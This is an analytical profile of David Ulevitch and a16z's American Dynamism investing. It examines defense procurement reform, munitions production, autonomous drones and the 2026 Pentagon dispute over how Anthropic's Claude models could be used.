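# David Ulevitch on AI for American defense and reforming government technology

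## Ulevitch's career and the American Dynamism funds

David Ulevitch is an American entrepreneur and investor who founded the internet security company OpenDNS and sold it to Cisco. He now leads the American Dynamism practice at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). American Dynamism is the firm's name for investing in companies that serve the US national interest, mainly in defense, energy, space and public safety. Ulevitch also argues publicly for changes in how the Pentagon buys weapons, how soldiers and police use AI, and how the federal government regulates technology.

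### From DNS to defense

The Domain Name System, or DNS, is the shared directory that turns the names people use into the numerical addresses computers use to find one another on the internet. Ulevitch told Arena Magazine's interview series *Principals* that he loved DNS because no government runs it and it works only through agreement.

Ulevitch launched his first DNS company, EveryDNS, while studying anthropology at Washington University in St. Louis, according to WashU's *An enterprising advocate*, and sold it to the internet company Dyn in 2010. Arena's introduction mistakenly calls the company EasyDNS; a16z's official biography, *David Ulevitch*, gives the correct name.

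Ulevitch founded OpenDNS in 2005. A company that answers DNS lookups can refuse to answer for addresses it knows to be malicious, so its service can also work as a security filter. Ulevitch first tried to sell that filter to households. The free version drew many users, but few would pay, and he told Arena that consumers would rather spend five dollars on a coffee than on a month of cybersecurity. Many businesses were already using the free service, and around 2010 he added reporting and access controls to the product for companies and began charging them. He also replaced much of the team, as he recalled in Sourcery's *$635M Exit → $600M Fund*. Cisco bought OpenDNS in 2015 for $635 million. Ulevitch then ran Cisco Security, a business with $2.4 billion in annual revenue and more than 5,000 employees.

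Ulevitch got his first government customers at Cisco. He never served in the military, but in The Full Ratchet's *504. American Dynamism*, a podcast interview from early 2026, he said he met veterans, intelligence agencies and the Pentagon through the job and came to respect the people who worked there. He joined a16z in 2018 and made his first defense investment a year later. He did not name the company in the interview, but a16z's *The Machine Age Fund* says the firm first invested in Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons, in 2019. The firm was interested in such hardware before he arrived, and led an early funding round for the drone maker Skydio in 2016.

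In a16z's 2025 discussion *David Ulevitch, Katherine Boyle, Ben & Marc*, the firm's co-founder Ben Horowitz recalled that he and Marc Andreessen already thought American business and American defense had drifted too far apart, but had no plan. Ulevitch wanted to recruit the investor Katherine Boyle, who later proposed the name American Dynamism.

### The investment thesis

a16z's official definition of American Dynamism includes companies for which government is a "customer, competitor, or key stakeholder", which could cover a good part of the economy. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that the practice backs whatever makes the American dream more real, by which he means a home in a good neighborhood with good schools and a short commute, in a country able to defend itself. The main categories are defense, energy, public safety and space, but transportation, logistics, manufacturing and supply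 chains also count. Healthcare would too if a16z didn't have a separate team for it.

In August 2025, Ulevitch made the financial case for investing in American industrial capacity to pension funds, insurers, endowments and sovereign wealth funds in *Investing Capital to Defend the Nation* (Ulevitch, 2025). He argues, roughly, that every portfolio depends on a secure country with working supply chains, and that no investor can diversify away the risk of losing those. Large investors should therefore fund American industrial capacity, because doing so reduces that risk and may also earn unusually high returns. He also argues that private capital is better placed than government to lead.

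If a stronger industrial base protects every portfolio, it also protects those of funds that invested nothing, so a pension manager could accept the security argument and still leave the investing to others. The manager needs a good return on the investment itself, so the case for private money depends on whether these companies can earn more than defense manufacturers traditionally have.

Ulevitch thinks they can, and part of the reason lies in how they sell. A prime is a large contractor, such as Lockheed Martin, that holds major weapons contracts directly with the Pentagon. In the traditional cost-plus arrangement, the government pays a contractor's audited costs plus a limited markup. Startups such as Anduril more often develop a product with investors' money and then sell it at a fixed price. (The two categories overlap. Boyle says that Anduril's generation had to become primes themselves,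 while companies founded around 2021 or later are often happy to work with the established ones.)

*Anduril's Product Pricing Advantage*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, explains why fixed prices can earn a contractor more than cost-plus contracts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a drone costs $100,000 to build and the contractor earns a 10 percent cost-plus markup, or $10,000. If engineers cut the cost to $70,000, the markup falls to $7,000, while a company with a fixed price of $110,000 would earn $40,000. The fixed-price company would lose $20,000 per drone if the cost rose to $130,000. Under a cost-plus contract, the taxpayer bears most of that risk.

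Ulevitch expects technology to bring much higher margins to fields where margins have been low, because his companies usually combine commodity hardware with advanced software. He told Hoffman (2026), in *Tech CEOs need to leave their 'God complex' behind*, that factory automation changes the economics of hardware too, and that "with a high rate of production" it can yield "high-margin outcomes". The production rate matters because an automated factory costs about the same whether it is busy or idle. The margin therefore depends on large, steady orders, which in defense come mainly from one government.

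### From contract to revenue

Ulevitch says a16z has consistently underestimated how large defense contracts can grow, and that it has also learned to ask how long a company will take to deliver on them. A software company can write a program once and sell any number of copies, but a missile company has to make each missile and can book the revenue only on delivery. For large sales, Congress must first appropriate the money and a military buyer must choose the product. The company may then need to set up a supply chain and a production line before it can ship anything, and a missing motor can hold up a whole drone. One product might ship immediately and another 18 months later, but a single total of signed contracts doesn't show the difference. Ulevitch says Anduril tracks the delay between contract and delivery for every product it sells.

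Investors call the result a J curve, in which years of spending with little revenue are followed, if things go well, by fast growth. Ulevitch told Arena that the curve is much slower in these sectors than in software. Venture money pays for the early years. After that, lenders will finance machines that cost $3 million to $5 million each, because the machines keep their resale value. A $400 million government commitment might also support $200 million in outside money for a factory.

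Anduril is the obvious company to check all this against, although it is private, so its numbers come from forecasts, company statements and outside estimates. Sacra's *Anduril's Lattice Anchored Ecosystem* puts its revenue at $420 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $2.1 billion in 2025. Washington Technology's *Anduril hauls in $5B for Series H round* (2026) reports $2.2 billion for 2025, citing a letter to investors in which the chief executive also claimed that Anduril had moved more than twice as many systems into production as before. Sacra also estimates a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods) of 40 to 45 percent, which would be well above a narrow cost-plus markup.

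It leaves out research and overheads, however, and Anduril loses money once these are included. Weinberg, in *Anduril Forecasts More Than $4 Billion in Sales, $1 Billion in Losses*, reports that the company expects revenue of about $4.3 billion in 2026 and an operating loss nearly 50% larger than in 2025. Sacra puts the 2026 loss at about $1.2 billion, or 28 cents per dollar of sales. The same figures imply a 2025 loss of around $0.8 billion, or about 38 cents per dollar. Anduril is losing more in total but less per dollar of sales, which is consistent with the middle of a J curve, though a company can also show this pattern for a long time without becoming profitable.

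Two space companies allow a firmer comparison because they are publicly traded and must publish their accounts. According to figures compiled by tenk.fyi, Rocket Lab's gross margin rose from 21 percent in 2023 to 34 percent in 2025 as revenue more than doubled. Its net loss still grew slightly, to $198 million. Firefly Aerospace lost $298 million in 2025 on revenue of $160 million, according to Quiver Quantitative. Rocket Lab's record supports Ulevitch on the effect of volume, though neither company had turned a profit.

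There has been very little time to test his stronger claim, about automated factories. *Anduril says Wall Street is next* (Salley, 2026) reports that Arsenal-1, Anduril's large plant in Ohio, began production only in the summer of 2026. The margins estimated for earlier years therefore cannot reflect it. Salley also reports that Anduril hopes to go public within two years, and a listing would bring audited accounts.

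Anduril's revenue is still small beside Lockheed Martin's tens of billions of dollars a year, as BNN Bloomberg's *Ticker Take* (2026) points out, and its valuation reflects expected growth. The May 2026 funding round, which a16z led with Thrive Capital, valued the company at $61 billion, about 28 times its 2025 revenue. Jeans and Wang (2026) reported in *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* that by July the company was discussing a valuation that would rival those of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. A venture fund can make large returns from valuations like these before anyone knows how much the factories earn.

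### One customer first, and the price of diesel

Founders often pitch Ulevitch a "dual-use" product, meaning one for both government and commercial buyers, because they assume investors distrust government sales. He would rather they chose one market. A new company has no sales organization, and building two at once doubles a job that many startups already fail at. Selling to government also means selling to several different customers, since Special Operations Command, the Space Force, the CIA and the NSA all buy differently. Once a company has matured, it can add the other market.

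Ulevitch's main example is Radiant Nuclear, where he sits on the board. The company is developing a small reactor to replace diesel generators. When a16z first invested, he saw a large commercial market, but civilian sales are heavily regulated, and he now expects government to be the main customer for the foreseeable future.

The price of fuel is a big part of the reactor's appeal. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that a16z evaluated the investment assuming diesel might cost $8 a gallon, but that the military can pay $200 a gallon once delivery to a forward base is included. A diesel generator produces very roughly 13 kilowatt-hours of electricity per gallon, so fuel alone costs about 62 cents per kilowatt-hour at $8 a gallon and more than $15 at $200. A site that draws one megawatt all year would spend about $5.4 million on fuel at the lower price and $135 million at the higher one. A reactor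 far too expensive for an ordinary town could therefore be cheaper than diesel at such a base.

The example is a strong argument against trucking fuel to remote outposts but a weaker one for small nuclear reactors. Ulevitch gave no source for the $200 figure, and "sometimes" suggests it is an extreme, so the number of bases that pay close to it matters as much as the price. A reactor also has to reach the base, and someone has to guard and run it. Ulevitch himself said that almost any power system looks attractive against $200 diesel. That would include solar panels with batteries, which he already considers good value.

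Radiant seems to have enough demand. Ulevitch told Arena that the company was building a factory and had enough orders to plan a second. But by his own test those orders are not yet revenue, and Radiant still needs a fuel supply, clear rules and multi-year federal commitments.

### The funds

Reports differ on how much money Ulevitch manages, mostly because some add two funds together. Before it had a dedicated fund, a16z committed $500 million to American Dynamism, as OODA Loop's *a16z announces 500 million commitment to American Dynamism investment portfolio* reported around the time of the firm's first American Dynamism summit in February 2023. *New Funds, New Era* (Horowitz, 2024) announced a $600 million American Dynamism fund in April 2024. *Why Are We Here?* (Horowitz, 2026) announced another $1.176 billion in January 2026, which Axios' *Andreessen Horowitz raises $15 billion for new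 funds* (2026) listed as American Dynamism Fund 2.

The two funds total exactly $1.776 billion, a nod to the year of American independence. Hoffman described that sum as a single fund, but Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that the latest fund was almost $1.2 billion and an earlier one was about $600 million.

The funds' total understates how much a16z has invested in American Dynamism. In his August 2025 essay, Ulevitch wrote that the practice had already invested billions of dollars. Its only dedicated fund at the time held $600 million, so most of that money must have come from elsewhere in the firm.

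In August 2026 the firm added the $1.1 billion Machine Age Fund for the physical equipment behind AI: chips, memory, networking, data centers, robotics and home appliances. Ulevitch was one of five partners who announced it, according to The Next Web's *a16z has raised $1.1bn to invest in the physical layer of AI*. Cooley, the law firm that advised on the deal, lists the fund separately from the January raise in *a16z Raises $1.1 Billion For The Machine Age Fund* (2026), so it does not belong in the American Dynamism total. The launch announcement cites Anduril and Skydio as examples of the firm's earlier hardware investments.

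### Holdings and financial interest

Six of a16z's holdings matter most for Ulevitch's policy views.

| Company | Business | Policies he favors that would help it |
|---|---|---|
| Anduril | Autonomous weapons and military software | Pentagon purchasing that is more open to new suppliers |
| Saronic | Autonomous boats | The same, with multi-year orders |
| Skydio | Drones | Better technology for soldiers and police |
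| Flock Safety | License-plate cameras | Police use of new technology |
| Radiant | Small nuclear reactors | Faster approvals and long-term federal commitments |
| Hadrian | Automated factories for precision parts | Moving manufacturing back to the United States |

Ulevitch led a16z's investments in Anduril, Skydio and Flock Safety, and he sits on the boards of Flock and Radiant. These companies stand to gain from policies he advocates, and a16z gains when they do. Venture capital partners usually get a share of fund profits, so he very likely gains personally too.

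His connection to these companies is a reason to give less weight to claims that rest on his word alone, such as the $200 diesel, than to claims outsiders can check. It doesn't make him wrong, and some of what he knows about production delays comes from watching these companies struggle with them. He is fairly open about the connection. The firm has a team in Washington that makes the case for startups to Congress. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that he sees its work as good for all companies, and added in the same answer that "we generally try to give our companies an unfair advantage".

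## Military production, procurement and competition with China

Large, steady orders would help the companies Ulevitch backs, but he also argues that they would help prevent a war. Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin (2025) write in *Why America Needs Dynamic Defense Reform* that "production is deterrence." A government thinking of starting a war has to consider how long its opponent can keep fighting. If China expected American missiles to run out within weeks, it could plan to survive the first attacks and wait. That plan would be worse if American factories could replace the missiles as quickly as troops fired them.

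Ulevitch argues that China manufactures more than the United States and makes many of the parts that American weapons need. He says American companies could narrow the gap, but the Pentagon's buying rules keep them out, so Congress should change the rules.

### Missiles and the parts inside them

Ulevitch and his co-authors write that some key munitions would run out in a week of war with a peer power. a16z's *Defense Acquisition Reform*, from early 2026, says munitions inventories would last three to four weeks in a war with China. Both figures could be right, since the first covers only some munitions. In published war games of a fight over Taiwan, long-range anti-ship missiles have run out in a week, although the result depends on how fast the players assume each side would fire.

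The wars with Iran provide firmer evidence. According to a16z, the United States used about a quarter of its THAAD interceptors, which shoot down ballistic missiles, in the twelve-day war of 2025. After the longer war of 2026, Ulevitch told Arena Magazine that replacing what American forces had fired would take years. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports him in general terms, concluding that the year's operations had exposed the "insufficient depth" of munitions stocks and persistent limits on industrial capacity.

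The shortage is real, but more production would not necessarily deter a war. Factories take years to build, so an opponent planning a short war would mainly consider the missiles already in storage. It might attack sooner if it expected American output to rise.

Ulevitch and his co-authors also write that China's manufacturing base outproduces America's "by orders of magnitude". This is wrong for manufacturing as a whole, since China's output is less than twice America's by value, but it is true of some goods, such as commercial ships.

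Ulevitch has better evidence on parts. In a16z's 2025 discussion, he said that China had put three of the firm's companies, which he did not name, on its "unreliable entities list" and that they could no longer buy Chinese batteries. That February, he had told Axios that the supply chain was probably the biggest defense problem people didn't discuss enough. He told The Full Ratchet that a missile's gyroscope might come from South Korea, but that South Korea would probably keep its gyroscopes for itself during a major war in the region. He wants the United States to get these parts from its own factories or from allies it could still reach in a war, such as Canada and Mexico. He is content for Taiwan to keep making many of the most advanced chips.

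As an investor, Ulevitch responds by investing further up the supply chain, from drones back to motors, batteries and minerals, which he calls "shifting left". His team noticed many of its companies needed the same kind of motor, so it backed a startup that makes motors in America. It also backed AMCA, which buys small component makers whose owners are retiring, or helps them modernize. Venture capital won't fill every gap. For example, Ulevitch worries about the supply of hospital saline, but he doesn't think making it would be a great business and thinks the government has to act.

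Changing how the Pentagon buys would not end the dependence on China, and could deepen it. Many commercial electronics contain Chinese parts, so buying more commercial products would probably mean buying more of those parts, unless sourcing rules prevented it. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists sourcing prohibitions among the proposals in the latest defense bills. Ulevitch wants both simpler purchasing and a supply chain free of China, but keeping China out of the supply chain requires some paperwork.

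### How the Pentagon buys a weapon

A new weapon starts as a requirement, a document in which the military describes what it needs. The service then asks for money through a budget process that plans several years ahead. Congress authorizes the program in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defense policy and purchasing rules, and releases the money in a separate appropriation, usually for one year at a time. A contracting office invites bids and picks a winner, and a losing bidder can file a protest, a formal claim that the office broke the rules.

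Major weapons programs took almost 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, according to a Government Accountability Office finding cited in RedState's *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026). The office audits federal programs for Congress. RedState, a conservative outlet, contrasts this record with the current administration's reforms. The average supports Ulevitch's complaint about speed, but it doesn't show how much of the delay came from purchasing rules rather than difficult engineering or unstable budgets.

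Ulevitch's own numbers are less reliable. He told Arena, without naming a source, that he had read that about $2 trillion in awarded contracts would not reach the Pentagon for over a decade. iQuasar's *FY2026 NDAA Signed into Law* puts authorized procurement for fiscal 2026 at $161.7 billion, so $2 trillion would be more than 12 years of procurement at that rate. He may have been remembering the planned cost of major weapons programs, which includes money not yet under contract. He and his co-authors also cite "over 5,000 pages of regulations" without a source, and the count would depend on which rulebooks they included.

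Ulevitch told Arena that the government should ask for a missile that can fly 1,000 kilometers, carry a certain payload and fit a certain launch tube. Instead it may specify the propellant or ask for the Tomahawk cruise missile by name, which prevents a company from selling it a different missile that does the same job.

A new company also struggles with tests of past performance, because it has no earlier defense contracts to show. Ulevitch complains that a competitor can get credit for old deliveries even if they were late or over budget.

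He also says officials worry so much about bid protests that they put compliance ahead of speed. But the right to challenge the government also protects newcomers. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that SpaceX and Palantir had to sue the government when they were starting out, and he credits them with making it easier for later startups to sell to it.

### The ten-year missile contract

Ulevitch's best example is a company that has a ten-year contract to supply missiles, while Congress appropriates the money one year at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company makes 100 missiles a year and each needs a $200,000 motor, so one year's motors cost $20 million. If the company buys three years' worth for $60 million and Congress drops the program after the first year, it is left with $40 million of motors that may have no buyer.

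The company therefore buys one year's worth of motors. If they take 12 months to arrive, the company waits a year after each new appropriation and may have to rehire workers too. The motor maker never gets an order large enough to justify a second production line.

Congress already has a partial remedy, called multiyear procurement, in which it approves several years of purchases under one contract. The contractor can then buy parts in bulk and usually gets some compensation if the government cancels. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* describes a bill with $40.6 billion for new multiyear contracts on nine munitions, including THAAD and the Tomahawk. The committee also wants "steady, predictable, and consistent funding increases", which is very close to Ulevitch's request. But the bill has only $1.9 billion for what the committee calls "new entrant munitions", such as low-cost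 cruise missiles. Most of the long-term money would go to missiles that the primes already make. The committee published the bill in November 2026, after the fiscal year it was meant to fund had begun.

### From weapon design to purchasing law

Ulevitch's earlier proposals were mostly about designing weapons. Smith and Ulevitch (2023) predicted in *How the U.S. Can Rewire the Pentagon for a New Era* that the winner of the next big war would resemble a distributed computer, with software directing large numbers of cheap, replaceable machines. Porter Smith, a former military helicopter pilot, worked on deals at a16z.

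They made seven proposals. The Pentagon should treat most hardware as a replaceable commodity and own the interfaces between components, so that companies can compete to supply each one. It should translate between data formats instead of imposing a single standard, automate the testing of new software, and update weapons remotely. Its networks should keep working after losing any one ship or aircraft. Purchasing officials should be rewarded for taking sensible risks on startups, since nobody now loses a job for choosing an established contractor.

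Smith and Ulevitch's best precedent was Have Blue, a stealth aircraft that Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works built partly from components of existing planes. The two prototypes together cost $30 million. They also pointed out that a B-21 bomber, at $700 million, costs 140 times as much as a Second World War B-24, adjusted for inflation. That comparison is less helpful because the B-21 has capabilities, including stealth, that the B-24 lacked.

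By September 2025, Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin were asking Congress for five changes to the purchasing process itself. Of the 2023 proposals, only the seventh, on officials' incentives, clearly reappeared. The five changes did not include government ownership of interfaces, which would keep any supplier, including a successful startup, from locking the Pentagon into its product.

| Reform | What it would change | What the fiscal 2026 law did |
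|---|---|---|
| Commercial first | Officials must consider products already on the market before ordering custom development | Made commercial buying easier, without the firm requirement a16z wanted |
| Portfolio acquisition | One official gets a budget for related capabilities and can move money between products | Created portfolio acquisition executives |
| Past performance | Bidders no longer need a record of defense contracts | Ordered guidance on counting commercial work |
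| Nontraditional contractors | More companies escape some Pentagon accounting and contracting rules | Added exemptions, but did not broaden the definition as a16z wanted |
| Workforce incentives | Officials gain from speed and good results as well as from avoiding mistakes | Changed how the Pentagon evaluates purchasing officials |

### Did Congress pass four of the five?

President Trump signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on December 18, 2025. Ulevitch told The Full Ratchet that he thought it included four of the five reforms. He couldn't remember which one was missing, but he was certain that it included commercial first.

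Congress clearly passed the portfolio acquisition reform. The law firm Greenberg Traurig lists the new executives under Section 1802, although they will still need Congress's permission to move much of their money. Taft's *FY26 NDAA* explains that Section 824 requires the defense secretary to issue guidance on accepting commercial projects as evidence of past performance. Startups will benefit only if contracting offices follow that guidance. The evidence for the change in how the Pentagon evaluates purchasing officials is a16z's own summary.

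Commercial first is harder to score. Section 1823 expands the use of commercial solutions openings, in which the Pentagon describes a problem and companies propose products to solve it. Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026), a commentary, suggests this "may prompt a monumental shift", and it would go some way toward answering Ulevitch's Tomahawk complaint. According to JD Supra's *FY2026 NDAA*, agencies must now justify in writing, at a senior level, any decision to bypass commercial products. a16z reads the law as weaker than that. It regrets that Congress dropped a Senate provision requiring commercial procedures for commercial items unless the Pentagon needs a defense-specific system. (Confusingly, this provision was also numbered 824, but in the Senate's bill.)

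a16z also says that Congress failed to broaden the definition of a nontraditional contractor. A company can lose this status by performing a single contract under the full Cost Accounting Standards, the detailed rules for tracking what government work costs. The firm would instead ask whether a company relies on the government to reimburse its research and bidding costs. Under that test Anduril, which pays for its own development, might stay "nontraditional" however large it became.

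Four out of five is therefore fair if partial successes count. But by a16z's own account, two of the five fell short, including commercial first, the one Ulevitch was sure of.

### What the Pentagon has done since

Field reports that lawmakers worry the Pentagon isn't using the flexible powers it has received in recent years. The Senate's fiscal 2027 bill would restrict some officials' travel until they met set objectives, and the House bill would speed up the previous year's commercial reforms. Both would give the government broader default rights to use contractors' technical data, which is closer to the 2023 essay than anything in the five reforms.

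The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July 2026. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed the bill because of the Iran war, not its purchasing rules. The Senate failed to bring its own version to the floor. In September the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, expected the chambers to begin negotiating soon. In November the Senate's appropriators were still citing the measure by its bill number.

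### Who checks the price

The fiscal 2026 law also loosened some checks on price. When a contract has no competition, the Pentagon often requires certified data on what the product costs to make, and it can recover money if the data prove false. iQuasar says the law raised the threshold for requiring this data from $2 million to $10 million, and the threshold for the Cost Accounting Standards from $2 million to $35 million. Commercial products are generally exempt from certified cost data at any price, so a preference for buying them can remove this check from large contracts too.

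A startup may not be able to afford the accountants that these rules require. Supporters of reform can also point out that a company selling at a fixed price pays for its own overruns, and competition may control prices better than an audit. Fixed prices and competition work well for a drone that builders and farmers also buy, because the Pentagon can see what those customers pay. An autonomous warship has no such market price, and after the first order the Pentagon may have only one possible supplier. Anduril's high estimated gross margin could come from efficient engineering or from high prices, and an outsider without cost data can't tell which.

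POGO wants Congress to strengthen both the law on certified cost data and the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Pentagon to report programs that go far over budget and to cancel, restructure or recertify them. The House bill includes two of the three Nunn-McCurdy changes POGO asked for. Little of this conflicts with Ulevitch's reforms. A contracting office could give a startup credit for its commercial record and still ask for cost data when there is only one seller.

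### Free markets and guaranteed orders

Ulevitch, Boyle and Cronin write that "free markets always outperform central planning". Yet Ulevitch wants the government, the main customer in this market, to commit money years in advance. These positions are compatible if he means that government should say what it needs and promise to pay, while companies work out how to make it. Horowitz gave a good example of this in the 2025 discussion. During the race to the moon, Washington promised to buy chips that met its specifications, which helped create the American chip industry.

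The word "always" is still too strong. China built the industrial lead that worries Ulevitch with heavy state direction. In the same discussion, Andreessen conceded that central control has some advantages for making 20 million tanks or a billion phones, and "production is deterrence" refers to production on that scale. Ulevitch and his co-authors also praise the purchasing system that helped win the Second World War. Under that system, a federal board rationed metals and stopped civilian car production in 1942.

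Two of his requests also conflict. Portfolio acquisition lets an official drop a disappointing product and spend the money on a better one, while a multi-year commitment guarantees the supplier that the official won't do so. The right choice probably depends on the product. Ulevitch admires how Ukraine can field a new version of a drone within a week, and a buyer working at that speed needs to be free to switch, whereas a company that must spend years building a missile factory needs the commitment.

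His comparison with Operation Warp Speed, the American program to develop COVID-19 vaccines, has a similar problem because it understates the government's role. Ulevitch called the program "capitalism at its best" and said the government "really stepped aside" to let companies compete. He said China failed because it couldn't draw on the same creativity. The US government chose which vaccines to support, paid for trials and factories, and ordered hundreds of millions of doses before regulators had authorized any. Pfizer took no federal development money, but it received a $1.95 billion order for 100 million doses, conditional on authorization.

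China did make Covid vaccines. The World Health Organization authorized shots from state-owned Sinopharm and privately run Sinovac for emergency use in 2021. They were less effective at preventing illness than the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, which supports Ulevitch's point about quality. Operation Warp Speed is good evidence that guaranteed orders can persuade companies to build capacity early, but this supports his case for multi-year contracts more than his case against planning.

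### Andreessen's seat on the Defense Policy Board

In June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth appointed Marc Andreessen to the Defense Policy Board, which advises the Pentagon's leaders on policy questions they raise. The board doesn't award contracts, but Andreessen now advises the department that must carry out purchasing reform, which would benefit the holdings of a16z, the firm he co-founded.

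The Next Web's *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon’s board, and the old line blurs* found no evidence of wrongdoing but raised the concern that members like Andreessen disclose their finances on a confidential form. Federal law bars them from taking part in particular matters that affect their financial interests, but the public can't see those interests and has to trust them to step aside. The rule also covers broad policy advice, the board's main job, less well than it covers decisions about individual contracts.

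Scott Amey, POGO's general counsel, worries about both what members recommend and what they can learn. In Raw Story's *'Here to raid the cupboards?'* (2026), he asks whether some will use their access to give an employer a competitive advantage. Raw Story also reports that Anduril's federal funding rose from about $760 million to $1.25 billion between comparable periods before and after Trump returned to office. Andreessen's appointment is too recent to explain much of that increase.

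The problem goes well beyond a16z. Cleveland-Stout (2026), in *Half the Members of Trump’s New Pentagon Policy Board*, counts at least eight of the board's 15 members with close ties to the defense industry and foreign governments. Defenders of Andreessen's appointment reply that the Pentagon spent decades buying overpriced hardware from a few contractors and needs advice from people who understand newer technology. The Pentagon could get that advice and still publish the advisers' financial disclosures.

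## AI in weapons, policing and civilian agencies

Ulevitch wants the Pentagon to buy faster partly because he thinks AI has changed which weapons are worth buying. He told Axios in February 2025 that the United States would no longer fight by moving a carrier group into a region and picking the day of battle. He expects it to fight instead with the cheap, software-directed machines he and Smith described in 2023. He also thinks elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how soldiers and police use such technology.

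### Drones that attack without a radio link

A remotely piloted drone usually relies on a radio link to its pilot and on GPS, and an enemy can jam both. Without GPS, a drone can work out where it is by comparing images from its camera with stored images of the ground. Computer vision, software that recognizes objects in images, can then pick out a vehicle and steer the drone into it. Ulevitch told Arena Magazine in 2026 that small systems could now find a target and attack it "without any human intervention", even with the radio jammed.

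A year earlier he had told Axios that regulation and policy would prevent a "fully autonomous robot warrior". The two statements don't strictly conflict, because in 2025 he was answering a question about wars fought solely by robots, and he also predicted that autonomy would play a very large part in the next major American war. But American policy doesn't stop machines from choosing what to attack, and a reader could have taken his answer to mean that it does.

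Pentagon Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Pentagon allows such weapons if commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Unless a weapon is exempt, senior officials must review it before development and again before troops receive it. A commander can exercise that judgment before launch by choosing the area, the type of target and the time limit.

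Ulevitch didn't say whether a person or the drone chooses the target, which determines whether his drones fit this definition. If a soldier picks a particular tank and the drone keeps tracking it after the radio fails, the drone works much like guided missiles that armies have used for decades. If the drone searches an area and picks a tank itself, it is an autonomous weapon. Such a drone is most useful under heavy jamming, which also prevents its operator from calling it back.

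Ulevitch hasn't said what error rate he would accept, or who should be held responsible if a drone hits the wrong truck. a16z argues that China is already building autonomous weapons at scale, and that America will let Beijing set the rules of war if it doesn't build them first. That is a reason to build the weapons, but it leaves open when a commander should use them.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

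Anthropic supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon under contract terms that limited how they could be used. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on February 26 that current models weren't reliable enough for such weapons, and that the law hadn't caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered personal data. He added that Anthropic had never objected to any particular military operation.

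Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering, gave a very different account at a16z's Washington summit, recorded in The a16z Show's *Emil Michael* (2026). He said he had found dozens of restrictions in contracts from the previous administration, including one on planning any operation that might lead to a strike. The commands responsible for the Middle East, the Pacific and Latin America relied on the model and had no second supplier. He said that after American forces seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, a senior executive at the supplier asked whether the raid had used its software. Michael took the question as a warning that the company might object.

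The day after Amodei's statement, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage American systems. OpenAI quickly signed its own agreement. It accepted lawful use in general but said the deal ruled out domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force.

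Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's designation, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for speaking publicly. In April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation under another law while it considered the case. The conflict continued in late June, when Newcomer's *Ben Smith on Trump, Anthropic & the Collision of Government* (2026) discussed the administration's view that Anthropic had to pick a side.

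Horowitz doubts that the dispute was about ethics. He told Ulevitch in The a16z Show's *Ben Horowitz on the Next Technology Era* (2026) that Anthropic wanted out. The military already depended on Claude and was about to go to war, so he thinks Anthropic could have gotten any reasonable term it asked for. He assumes the Pentagon would rather accept a restriction than lose a supplier, but its decision to ban Anthropic suggests otherwise.

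### What the "God complex" charge covers

Ulevitch sided with the Pentagon in March. He told Hoffman "I don't want to be the person they call" to approve a command, and said he didn't have a "God complex". Michael had already used that phrase against Amodei in February (Lazarus, 2026, *Emil Michael, the Silicon Valley exec turned Trump official leading the war*).

Ulevitch argues that a supplier shouldn't decide how the people who serve the country use its tools. His reasons are that elected leaders make the laws, there is plenty of oversight, and those who serve should have the best tools. A supplier can limit military use by refusing to sell, by agreeing on restrictions in advance, or by keeping a veto during operations, and his argument is stronger against some of these than others.

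The argument is strongest against a veto, because an executive who could stop a military operation halfway through would hold a power that no voter gave him, and soldiers could die while he decided. There is little evidence that Anthropic had this power. Michael said only that the software could "in theory" stop mid-operation, if its maker had designed it to turn off when a customer broke the terms. Anthropic told the California court that it couldn't switch off or alter Claude once the model was running on the Pentagon's classified systems.

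Restrictions the government agreed to in advance are harder to call undemocratic, because officials who answer to an elected president could have rejected the terms and bought elsewhere. In July 2025, under the current administration, the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

Michael's best reply is that a vague restriction can give a company a veto. If a contract forbids planning for certain strikes, someone has to decide whether a particular plan is covered, and a commander with no other supplier can't easily ignore the company's answer. Clearer terms and a second supplier would solve much of this problem. Smith and Ulevitch's 2023 proposal for government-owned interfaces had a similar aim.

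In 2018, after employees protested, Google decided not to renew its contract for Project Maven, which used AI to analyze drone footage. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, and Michael now calls Google a great partner. Ulevitch told a16z in 2025 that holding the best technology back from soldiers and police "just seems wrong". People can share that moral view, but it doesn't follow from democratic authority, because a company can decline to work for a government that voters chose.

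Anthropic's strongest argument concerns oversight, because Ulevitch's trust in it is least justified where operations are secret and the law is old. Michael himself said that Congress might need to update the surveillance laws, though he thought a company had no right to fill the gaps in them. Horowitz told Ulevitch that if an official broke the Pentagon's rules, someone would certainly leak it to the press. But leaks are a poor safeguard, because they come after the harm and the government can prosecute leakers. Anthropic also has a technical reason to refuse some uses, since a company that expects its product to misidentify targets can say so without claiming to know better than voters.

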